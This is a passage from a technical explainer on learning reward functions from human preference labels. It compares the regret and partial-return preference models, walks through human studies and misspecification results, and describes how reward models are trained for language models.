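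2. These probabilities rank all segments from least to most regret. The learned reward function and the judge's therefore produce the same ranking.
3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. Some optimal segment always exists, so the top of the ranking contains all the optimal segments and no others.
4. The two reward functions therefore agree on which actions are optimal in each state. A policy is optimal if it uses only such actions, so both have the same set of optimal policies.

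The third step fails for partial return because the highest partial return in a data set has no fixed meaning, and may belong to a bad gamble that happened to win. With regret, zero means "optimal" under every reward function. Adding 2 to every reward on the grid, for example, can now be detected. At γ = 0.999, the regret of the move onto the destination would rise from 0 to 948, because the vehicle would give up 1,000 points from driving forever in exchange for 52.

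The labels also rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because it predicts that every comparison is a tie, and a single consistent preference contradicts that. This function is a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where it is compatible with any expert demonstration because it makes every action optimal.

### How much the proof needs

The proof assumes unlimited labels on every pair. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 6,400 three-move segments, which form more than 20 million pairs. Far fewer pairs may be enough in practice if the rewards depend on a few features, but the labels contain no direct evidence about roads that none of the clips show. Rawat draws the same conclusion about comparison data in general.

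The theorem also assumes exact regret and an unrestricted choice of reward function. Knox and colleagues' own algorithm meets neither condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results. In most of their experiments, they fix the discount factor at 1 instead of learning it.

Even a perfect solution is only guaranteed to work in the task where the judges gave their labels. In the gamble with r = 11, the regret labels depend only on the average of the two outcomes, which is 0.5. A learned reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average and fits just as well. If the chance of winning later drops to one in five, the true average falls to −5.8, but the learned one is still positive at 0.2, so the agent gambles when it shouldn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any data that depend only on action values, if rewards can depend on the next state. Unlimited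 noisy labels based on partial return would determine the reward for each outcome separately, provided the zero point was known.

The most doubtful assumption is that judges follow the model. If they instead judge by the change in expected return, which includes luck, they rank the win above the safe action and the loss below it at both r = 11 and r = 9, so even their noiseless labels again do not determine which action is best. Inattention causes a different problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the difference in reward by the judge's attention before applying the logistic curve, so a gap of 4 at a quarter of full attention has the same effect on the labels as a gap of 1. Unless attention always stays above some minimum, no finite number of labels can guarantee that even two options are ranked correctly.

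## How well the preference models predict human choices

Testing whether people follow a preference model requires knowing their reward function, which is usually what the labels are collected to infer. Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward function before asking for their preferences. They could then calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which better predicted people's choices.

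### The delivery study

The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and told people to make as much money as possible with the delivery vehicle. Participants drove it around practice maps that each introduced one or two rules, and then made two trips on the 10-by-10 map used in the study. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

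The researchers kept data from only 50 of the 143 participants. They dropped 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the vehicle hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining participants gave 1,812 usable preferences on 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe attentive people who understood the task, and they exclude some of the worst mistakes.

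Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the difference between them would probably be smaller on randomly chosen clips.

The researchers gave each model the true rewards, multiplied by a scaling factor fitted to the labels. Using ten-fold cross-validation, they fitted the factor on nine tenths of the labels, measured the loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

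| Preference model | Average loss per label | Typical probability given to the actual label | Accuracy of a well-calibrated forecaster with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% | 74% |
| Fitted weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 58% | 76% |

The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices, calculated from the loss. The last column gives the accuracy of a forecaster with the same loss who is equally confident about every pair and right as often as that confidence implies. By that measure, switching from partial return to regret is like going from 69 to 74 per cent accuracy.

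The gap of 0.047 means that the regret model makes a single label only about 5 per cent more probable. This advantage multiplies across labels, so about 64 independent labels would typically favour the regret model by 20 to 1. Over all 1,812 labels, the ratio is about 10³⁷ to 1. This overstates the evidence, because each person gave about 36 labels and one person's answers are not independent. Still, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

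A loss of 0.573 is harder to judge in absolute terms. People answer inconsistently, which keeps the loss above some unknown limit, and each "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 whatever the model predicts. Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant share of random answers to the models, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, and fitted that share to the data. The losses did not improve, perhaps because the filter had already removed many careless participants.

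### Whether the start and end of a clip matter

Nothing on the delivery map is random, so regret differs from partial return only by also counting the values of a clip's first and last states. If people ignored these values, the start and end states would not affect their choices between clips with the same difference in partial return. The researchers tested this on pairs in which the first clip's partial return was lower by exactly 1 or exactly 2, the only differences with enough suitable data. In both sets of pairs, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's position more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

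The last row of the table gives the fitted weights, which were −0.18 for the value of the starting state, 0.34 for the rewards in the clip and 0.32 for the value of the final state. The regret model assumes three weights of equal size, with the first negative, and the partial return model assumes that the first and last are zero. People therefore gave the final state's value almost as much weight as the rewards, but corrected for the starting state's value only about half as much as regret assumes.

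This can change the prediction. In the earlier example of a detour to a coin and an approach from further away, regret predicts that 73 per cent of judges prefer the approach. The fitted weights predict 44 per cent, because the detour starts closer to the destination and the weights only partly correct for that.

Memory could produce the same imbalance. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warned that people who watch a clip may give too much weight to its most intense moments and its ending (the peak–end rule). They may also take into account what almost happened. The fitted weights show that the end of a clip matters, but not that people choose by anything like calculating regret.

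### From predictions to policies

A more accurate preference model is useful mainly if it leads to better policies. Knox and colleagues scored policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

The first test measured how well each model would work if people followed it perfectly. On 100 randomly generated maps, a program labelled random three-move clips according to one of the models, and an algorithm using the same model learned a reward function from the labels.

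| Number of labels | Maps with near-optimal driving, regret | Maps with near-optimal driving, partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did significantly better than partial return with every number of labels tested except three, whether or not the labels contained noise. Its advantage depends on clip length, though. In a smaller test on 30 maps with noiseless labels, longer clips made partial return much better but made no significant difference to regret. At 20 moves per clip, the two did about equally well.

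The researchers split the 1,812 human-labeled preferences into equal parts and trained on each part separately. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was significant at about 36 and 90 labels but not at 18 (p = 0.076). On this map, the regret model's main benefit is that it needs fewer labels.

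The learned reward functions should also work on other maps with the same rewards. On 100 such maps, reward functions learned with the partial return model failed to produce near-optimal driving about twice as often as those learned with the regret model when the training set had about 90 or 360 labels. The failure rates were roughly equal at about 180 labels and at the smallest and largest training set sizes. This uneven pattern has no obvious explanation, so the exact ratios may be partly due to chance.

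Partial return did this well only because of extra data. From the 1,437 labels in the study's first round, it learned a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. The regret model scored 0.999 with the same labels. The researchers then collected a second round solely to help partial return. It included pairs in which one clip ends early, which help determine a constant that comparisons of equally long clips can't determine. When they removed only those pairs from the full data set, the score fell back to −12.7. The full data set therefore favors partial return, and a designer who didn't know about the problem could have got a useless policy.

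The model with fitted weights had the lowest loss in predicting people's choices. But when Knox and colleagues used each model to learn reward functions from the human labels, the regret model produced policies that were at least as good at every training size.

### Changing the judge instead of the model

If people don't quite follow a preference model, one can also try to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rewards of the delivery task, then tried to steer their answers towards a target model by displaying that model's statistic beside each clip, training people to use it, or rewording the question. The table gives the share of labels that a noiseless version of the target model predicts correctly. The last column shows whether the intervention significantly lowered the target model's cross-entropy loss.

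| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, intervention | Significantly lower loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Showing the statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
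| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

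Showing participants the statistic is a proof of concept, because computing it requires already having the reward function. The display called partial return the "score" and regret the "opportunity cost", and nobody told participants to use these numbers. About a quarter of the labels still did not match the displayed statistic.

Training doesn't require a known reward function in the task where people give their labels. Participants learned to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most that the vehicle could still earn. They then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. In the main part, they were asked which path had the higher value of the statistic they had learned, so the results show that people can apply a rule, not that they prefer the paths it favours. People trained on partial return rated how often they agreed with the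 rule at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those trained on regret rated it at 6.3.

Labels that fit the model better did not always lead to better policies. After people were trained on partial return, their labels followed that model much more closely, but the algorithm often learned poor reward functions from them. The clips came from random moves, and the data lacked some of the pairs that partial return needs to determine the constant. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs in which only one clip reaches the destination improved the results considerably.

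#### When regret training did not carry over

In the follow-up experiment, people learned a statistic in the delivery task and then labelled clips from a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids. Training on partial return carried over to the new task, but training on regret had no measurable effect on the labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. The regret group found it harder to focus (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 means "very difficult") and rated their own ability to calculate the statistic lower (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. Their other explanation, that there was little room for improvement, seems at least as plausible. The control group already agreed with regret 73 per cent of the time, and the successful regret interventions reached only about 75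 or 76 per cent.

The regret group's labels still led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's. The researchers judged such differences from the learning curves without a formal test, so this result deserves less weight than the finding of no effect on the labels.

#### What the wording of the question did

The easiest intervention is to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved people's preferences significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

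The version with random tunnels could test whether people judge a decision or its outcome, because luck affects the change in expected return but not regret. Among people who answered the ordinary question, the change in expected return predicted 67.8 per cent of labels and regret predicted 65.9 per cent, a difference too small to settle the matter with ten people. As before, asking about decision-making had no significant effect. The researchers chose the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favour the change in expected return, but it made the labels significantly more probable under regret. Wording can evidently influence the answers, but the researchers could not reliably predict how.

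All these tests treat each label as a separate observation, but in most experiments the hundreds of labels in each group came from only nine or ten people. The p-values therefore make the effects look more certain than they are. The researchers also frequently excluded participants, sometimes at uneven rates across groups. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

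#### The control groups as a second test

The control groups also provide new evidence on which model better predicts human choices. In the training experiment, the new task and the question experiment, regret predicted 69 to 73 per cent of the control group's labels, and partial return only 54 to 60 per cent. These people came from a different recruitment site, Prolific, and had seen only the partial return while practising. In the experiment that displayed the statistics, even the control group had seen the "opportunity cost" during practice, which may have nudged them towards choices that fit the regret model.

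The control groups in these later experiments confirm that people consider where a clip leaves the vehicle as well as the rewards within the clip. But both clips in each pair started from the same state, so the starting value cancels out. The experiments therefore can't show whether people allow for one clip starting from a better state than the other, which is the part of the regret model that fitted worst in 2022.

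### Evidence from other teams and tasks

The four people who wrote the intervention study also worked on the 2022 study, and both studies used small grid worlds with rewards that the researchers taught to participants. Teaching the rewards makes the statistics measurable, but people may judge differently when the goals are their own and nobody has assigned a value to each event. It is also easier to see how a clip is likely to continue on a small map than with a robot that has many joints.

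The weighted sum that Kim and colleagues learned from real people's labels clearly outperformed the plain sum in mazes, but the results for simulated walking and hopping robots were less consistent. For the robots, the weighted sum scored 84 on average and the plain sum 62, but nearly all of that difference came from the one-legged hopper, and the two were almost equal on the two-legged walker. The plain sum did better on two of the 12 data sets overall, by less than five points each. These results suggest that adding up rewards equally is sometimes a poor description of human judgement. However, the comparison didn't include regret, and the weighted model also used a different kind of neural network.

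*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, gives an example that goes against partial return. Five volunteers compared clips and could see each clip's total reward as a guide for close calls. In the example, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total. According to the paper, behaviour with a high total can still look clumsy or indirect. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with the delivery task, where a quarter of labels went against the displayed score.

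Hejna and colleagues used human labels to test learning based on the regret model on simulated robots, with mixed results. They compared whole algorithms, so the preference model is only one possible reason for the differences.

Even in the delivery task, the evidence that people care about the end of a clip does not show what future they imagine. They might imagine perfect driving (as in the regret model) or the same driver continuing (as in *SP3O*), or they may be wrong about what would follow, as Marklund and Van Roy allow. Clips of an obviously bad driver stopping next to the destination could help separate the first two accounts, because the best possible continuation would be much better than the likely one.

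## What is learned when the assumed preference model is wrong

Evidence from human judges favours regret over partial return, but most algorithms still assume partial return. Given unlimited labels, such an algorithm finds a reward function whose predicted preference probabilities are as close as possible to the judges' real ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that appear more often count for more in this fit. If no reward function matches the judges on every pair, the result depends on which pairs of clips the judges saw.

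### The same judges, different pairs

Suppose judges go by regret, and an algorithm that assumes partial return has only one number left to learn, the extra reward w for collecting a coin. The coin is really worth 1. The data contain two kinds of pairs:

- **Junction pairs:** two equally long roads lead to the destination, and only one of the clips takes the road with a coin. Skipping the coin has a regret of 1, so 73 per cent of judges prefer the clip with the coin.
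- **Detour pairs:** one vehicle turns back for a coin, as in the earlier example, and the other drives straight on. Turning back has a regret of 1, so only 27 per cent of judges prefer the clip with the coin.

Under partial return, these pairs are identical because in each pair one clip contains one more coin than the other. The algorithm must therefore predict the same probability, logistic(w), for both. The best fit sets this probability to the overall share of judges who chose the coin.

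| Junction pairs in the data | Judges who choose the coin | Fitted reward for a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.57 |

The judges want the same thing in every row. More labels in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

Even when the preference model is right, the outcome can depend on how often each pair appears if the learner cannot represent the true reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves this for direct preference optimisation, in which a language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. Few language models can express every possible reward function, and in bad cases training reverses some preferences or leaves the model with a lower average reward than it started with.

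For data on written responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing responses to any given prompt are statistically independent. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating dependence between them as a warning sign that the model may not fit. The responses are clearly dependent if someone wrote each winner by editing the loser. However, the model can also fit some data in which the responses are dependent.

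### Advantage mistaken for reward

The coin example fails because a single number has to fit pairs with opposite preferences. If the reward could depend on where the vehicle is and which way it turns, the algorithm could fit both kinds of pairs. Knox and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such an algorithm learns.

Both preference models sum some function over a segment's moves, so an algorithm that assumes partial return can fit regret-based labels equally well. It then learns the optimal advantage but treats it as the reward. For an agent three cells from the destination, the algorithm would ideally learn 0 for a move towards the destination, −1 for a bump against the edge and −2 for a move away, although the real reward is −1 for each.

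An agent that trains on the exact advantages still learns the right behaviour. The proof is short:

1. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and no action has a positive one. The agent can therefore never collect a total above 0.
2. An agent that always takes a best action collects exactly 0, so the highest possible return from every state is 0.
3. The value of an action is its reward now plus γ times the highest return from the next state. The highest return is 0, so the action's value is just its advantage. The best actions are those with an advantage of 0, and these are also the best actions under the judges' own reward function.

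The discount factor drops out in the last step because it multiplies zero. In the earlier example with two destinations, if the judge doesn't discount, a vehicle trained on the judge's advantages drives east at any γ, whereas one trained on the real rewards with γ = 0.9 drives west. Knox and colleagues point out in their slides that the judge's own discount factor still matters, because it is used to compute the advantages.

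Exact advantages are also easy to learn from. They equal the original reward after potential shaping with V\* as the potential:

A\*(s, a) = expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell recommended this potential in their 1999 paper on shaping. The reward for a move then already reflects its later effects, so an agent doesn't have to discover that the move leads to reward ten steps later. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random maps with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. It learned fastest from exact advantages, more slowly from advantages estimated from 100,000 noiseless labels, and slowest from the true reward. They had tuned the algorithm's settings on estimated advantages, which may have widened the gap between those and the true reward.

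If the learned function is an advantage function, the agent can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state, without any trial and error. Knox and colleagues recommend this over treating the function as a reward.

Like a learned policy, an advantage depends on the map on which people gave their labels. Suppose a barrier later closes the road to the west. Driving west now leaves the vehicle where it is, but the learned reward for that move is still 0, the highest available, so the vehicle pushes against the barrier forever. Under the real reward, the vehicle would lose 1 point for each failed attempt and would look for another road.

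### How loops magnify errors

Real data give only an estimate of the advantage, and comparisons of equally long segments don't determine its zero point, just as they don't for rewards. If training adds 1.5 to every value, even bumping against the edge earns a reward of 0.5, so without discounting the vehicle keeps collecting reward and never arrives.

The error doesn't have to be the same everywhere. A loop is a series of moves that ends in the state where it began, and one loop with a positive total reward is enough to keep an undiscounted agent from finishing. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent tries to end the task, even if the judges want it to continue.

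Discounting limits how much return can be lost to errors in the learned reward. If every learned reward is within e of a reward function that produces the right behaviour, the return of any policy is off by at most e/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest return under the learned rewards can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most twice that amount. For e = 0.01, this limit is 0.2 points at γ = 0.9 but 20 points at γ = 0.999.

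Knox and colleagues tested whether loops explain the failures. They trained an agent with each learned function as its reward, and they also used the function directly by picking the action with the highest value. Adding a constant to every value does not change which action is picked directly. They predicted that training would do worse than direct picking if the best loop had a positive total and the task should end, or if it had a negative total and the task should continue. In the opposite cases, they predicted that training would do at least as well.

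The 1,080 test runs covered 90 tiny maps, three amounts of data (10, 100 and 1,000 labels), two segment lengths, and labels with and without noise. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the other 75, 73 went as predicted, and in the remaining two both methods were close to optimal. This strongly supports the explanation, although the prediction came from an analysis of 90 small maps, apparently the same ones. Nobody yet knows what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given run, so a designer can't tell in advance which way an agent will err.

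Padding finished trips with steps worth exactly 0 helps set the zero point here too. An arrival followed by two padding steps has zero regret, and so do three good moves in a row. If every good move has the same learned value, that value must be 0 for the two totals to match.

On 30 random maps, padding brought the highest value in each state significantly closer to zero for every data set size. It also improved the policies of agents that trained on the learned function, except with the smallest data set, which had 300 labels. It made little difference to direct picking. The highest values still did not reach zero exactly, and Knox and colleagues warn that even with padding, agents often acquire an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task.

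A designer could subtract the highest value in each state from every value in that state, making the highest value zero. In a test on 90 small maps, this removed every difference between the two methods. But if the judges actually used partial return, the subtraction could do serious harm. Three cells from the destination, every move has a real reward of −1, so the subtraction would make all of these rewards 0 and remove the vehicle's incentive to go there.

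### Other mismatches

The reverse mistake, treating preferences based on immediate reward as if they were based on advantage, can be worse. Marklund and Van Roy describe a world with a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a small negative reward, say −0.01 per step. Moving out of it gives a reward of 0, but every action in the bad state gives −1. Judges who compare single moves by their immediate reward slightly prefer moving to staying. An algorithm that interprets this preference as a difference in advantage learns that moving is better, so the agent leaves the good state.

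Assuming that the judge compares clips by bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's estimate of future rewards to the rewards in a clip, is the most robust choice when the judge actually compares them some other way. The table shows when unlimited labels lead to a reward function that matches the judge's goals, provided the algorithm has an accurate model of the environment.

| What the judge uses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
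|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The algorithm in the last column does well on partial-return labels because it can set its estimate of the future to zero everywhere, but it has to learn an extra set of unknowns.

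The mistake in the bottom-left cell is plausible because people seem to care where a clip ends. Suppose a judge compares single moves by the reward plus the value of the final state, and padding has fixed the zero point. One cell from the destination, a bump scores −1 + 50 = 49 and an arrival scores 50. An algorithm that assumes partial return treats these scores as rewards. The vehicle can then earn more by bumping repeatedly, at 49 points each time, than by arriving, which earns 50 points only once.

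### When small errors stay small

No formula will ever describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward. Most research on this question is about inferring rewards from demonstrations rather than preferences. Both methods assume a formula that links rewards to choices, then search for the rewards that best explain the observed choices.

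Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Given any data set from a task with continuous actions, such as setting the power of an engine, they can construct a hypothetical person who is as close as they like to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

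The encouraging result applies if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

If the average divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.02 when c = 1 and at most 2 when c = 0.01. Small modelling errors therefore lead to small squared errors when the data depend strongly on the reward.

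The logistic curve flattens as the difference in scores grows, so a slightly wrong link function has little effect on close pairs but can considerably distort the size of large score differences.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and recorded ten real people playing a moon-landing game. The reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model approached the actual behaviour. Each task had only one unknown, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results are weak evidence about a neural network with thousands of weights. Their bound for short-sightedness is also very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of 400, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

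In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were nearly rational harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person settles for a small reward nearby because they don't see the large one further away. An algorithm that assumes the person has foresight infers that the two rewards are almost equal.

### When small errors grow

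Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the assumed model are harmless. The most robust model they study is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. With unlimited data, it recovers the right optimal policies whatever the exact shape of the noise, as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. A model that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any deviation. If the learned reward also has to rank all the suboptimal policies correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong temperature.

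A second paper by the same researchers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, ignoring the scale of the rewards. By this measure, if a model's predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the learned reward.

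If two actions have values of 0.01 and 0, the Boltzmann model at a temperature of 1 predicts that a person picks the first action 50.25 per cent of the time. If the values are swapped, it predicts 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

This reversal would be a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' squared distance but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure. Which measure is more appropriate depends on why the difference looks small. A reversal does little harm if the person hardly cares which action the agent takes, but it could be disastrous if the person cares a great deal and answers almost at random.

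Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the reward. Suppose the person discounts at 0.98 and the algorithm assumes 0.99. The algorithm can add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing any behaviour it predicts. At the person's discount factor, the term that leaves behaviour unchanged is 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the reward is off by 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets 10 extra points each time it enters that state.

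Regret-based comparisons have the same weakness, because potential shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. This is a worst case, though, since the data give no reason to choose such a large potential and a penalty on large rewards would discourage it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still included. They also prove a similar negative result for small errors in the assumed environment dynamics.

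### Changing judges and hidden states

A fixed preference model also fails if people are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches such a person choose. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, copying the person's latest choice does almost as well as the person does, but no algorithm can always recover the value of the other options. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers no longer reveals whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The observer can recover the full reward function, up to a constant, if the person's reward estimates become accurate and their choices keep some Boltzmann noise, because the person then still sometimes chooses the other options.

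Sometimes the algorithm can't observe everything that affects the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give the example of a program that has access to a user's words but not the user's goals. Their algorithm estimates the hidden state at each step with a learned model of the environment, then uses these estimates to fit a reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Collecting more comparisons reduces the error from limited preference data but not the error from an inaccurate environment model, so more comparisons eventually stop helping.

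These errors could also build up, because each estimate of the hidden state depends on the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both range from 0 to 1. The expected error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that each step adds, which is twice that error at α = 0.5 and ten times at α = 0.9. Overlap helps because earlier errors fade when different states tend to lead to the same next states.

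This condition is demanding: if κ_Φ is 0.5, any two states must share more than 60 per cent of their next-state probabilities. A deterministic grid world never meets it, because two cells can lead to entirely different cells, which makes κ_P zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimates may still be accurate when it fails. Ignoring the hidden state does not solve the problem, because a reward model given only the latest observation must assign the same score to situations that share that observation, even when people judge them differently.

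## Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the shortest possible segments. The state is a prompt x, which in a chat is the whole conversation so far, and the single action is a complete response y. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so neither has a better starting point. The partial return of a one-move segment is just its reward r(x, y), and the loss on a label that prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

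loss = −log logistic(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Papers usually write σ for the logistic function. Developers can add margins to this loss for strong preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2. Disagreement between judges distorts the loss in the ways described earlier.

### A language model with a single output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model is usually the same network with a different last layer, which combines the list into one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the standard practice of using only the number at the last token and ignoring the others during training. The output at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only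 the last output depends on the whole response.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network, built from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. The new layer started with random weights. For InstructGPT, OpenAI started from GPT-3 models that had already learned from demonstrations written by people. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward models had 6 billion weights, although the largest policy had 175 billion. OpenAI chose the smaller size because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-weight reward model could be unstable.

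### Learning from rankings

Reading a prompt takes time, so it is efficient to ask the judge about several responses at once. Ziegler and colleagues' judges picked the best of four. The loss is the negative logarithm of Luce's choice rule:

loss = −log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + … + exp(r(x, y₄)))]

where y_b is the chosen response.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. The team then averaged the loss over all pairs from a prompt and made one update. The model then has to score each response only once, so nine scores are enough to compute the loss for all 36 pairs.

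Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the network currently scores them 2, 1, 1.5 and 0. The scores put only B and C in the wrong order. The force in the table is 1 − P, as before.

| Pair | Difference in scores | Loss | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
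| B over D | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |

The average loss is 0.401. The net forces are +0.77 on A, +0.62 on B, −0.82 on C and −0.57 on D, so the update mainly separates B from C. These forces add up to zero, so the loss never pushes all the scores in the same direction.

If the labeller had picked only the best response, A, the loss would be 0.747 and the forces on the four scores would be +0.53, −0.17, −0.29 and −0.06. B's score would then fall even though B is the second-best response, because the choice contains no information about the order of the other three.

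The six comparisons in a ranking are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The sum of the six losses, 2.40, is therefore not exactly the negative log-likelihood of the ranking. Under Luce's rule, the labeller picks A from four responses, then B from the remaining three, then C from the last two. The probability of the ranking is 0.474 × 0.331 × 0.818 = 0.128, so its negative log-likelihood is 2.05.

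OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not seen with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers who had supplied the training data. Those labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

### Training the policy on the learned reward

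The language model that will answer users is the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both teams used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient algorithm, and subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

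Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model, and λ, which many papers call β, is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a response has a reward of 3. If the policy produces that response 20 times as often as the starting model did, the penalty is 0.5 × log 20 ≈ 1.5, which leaves half the reward.

The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the judges rated only whether a passage was cheerful or descriptive.

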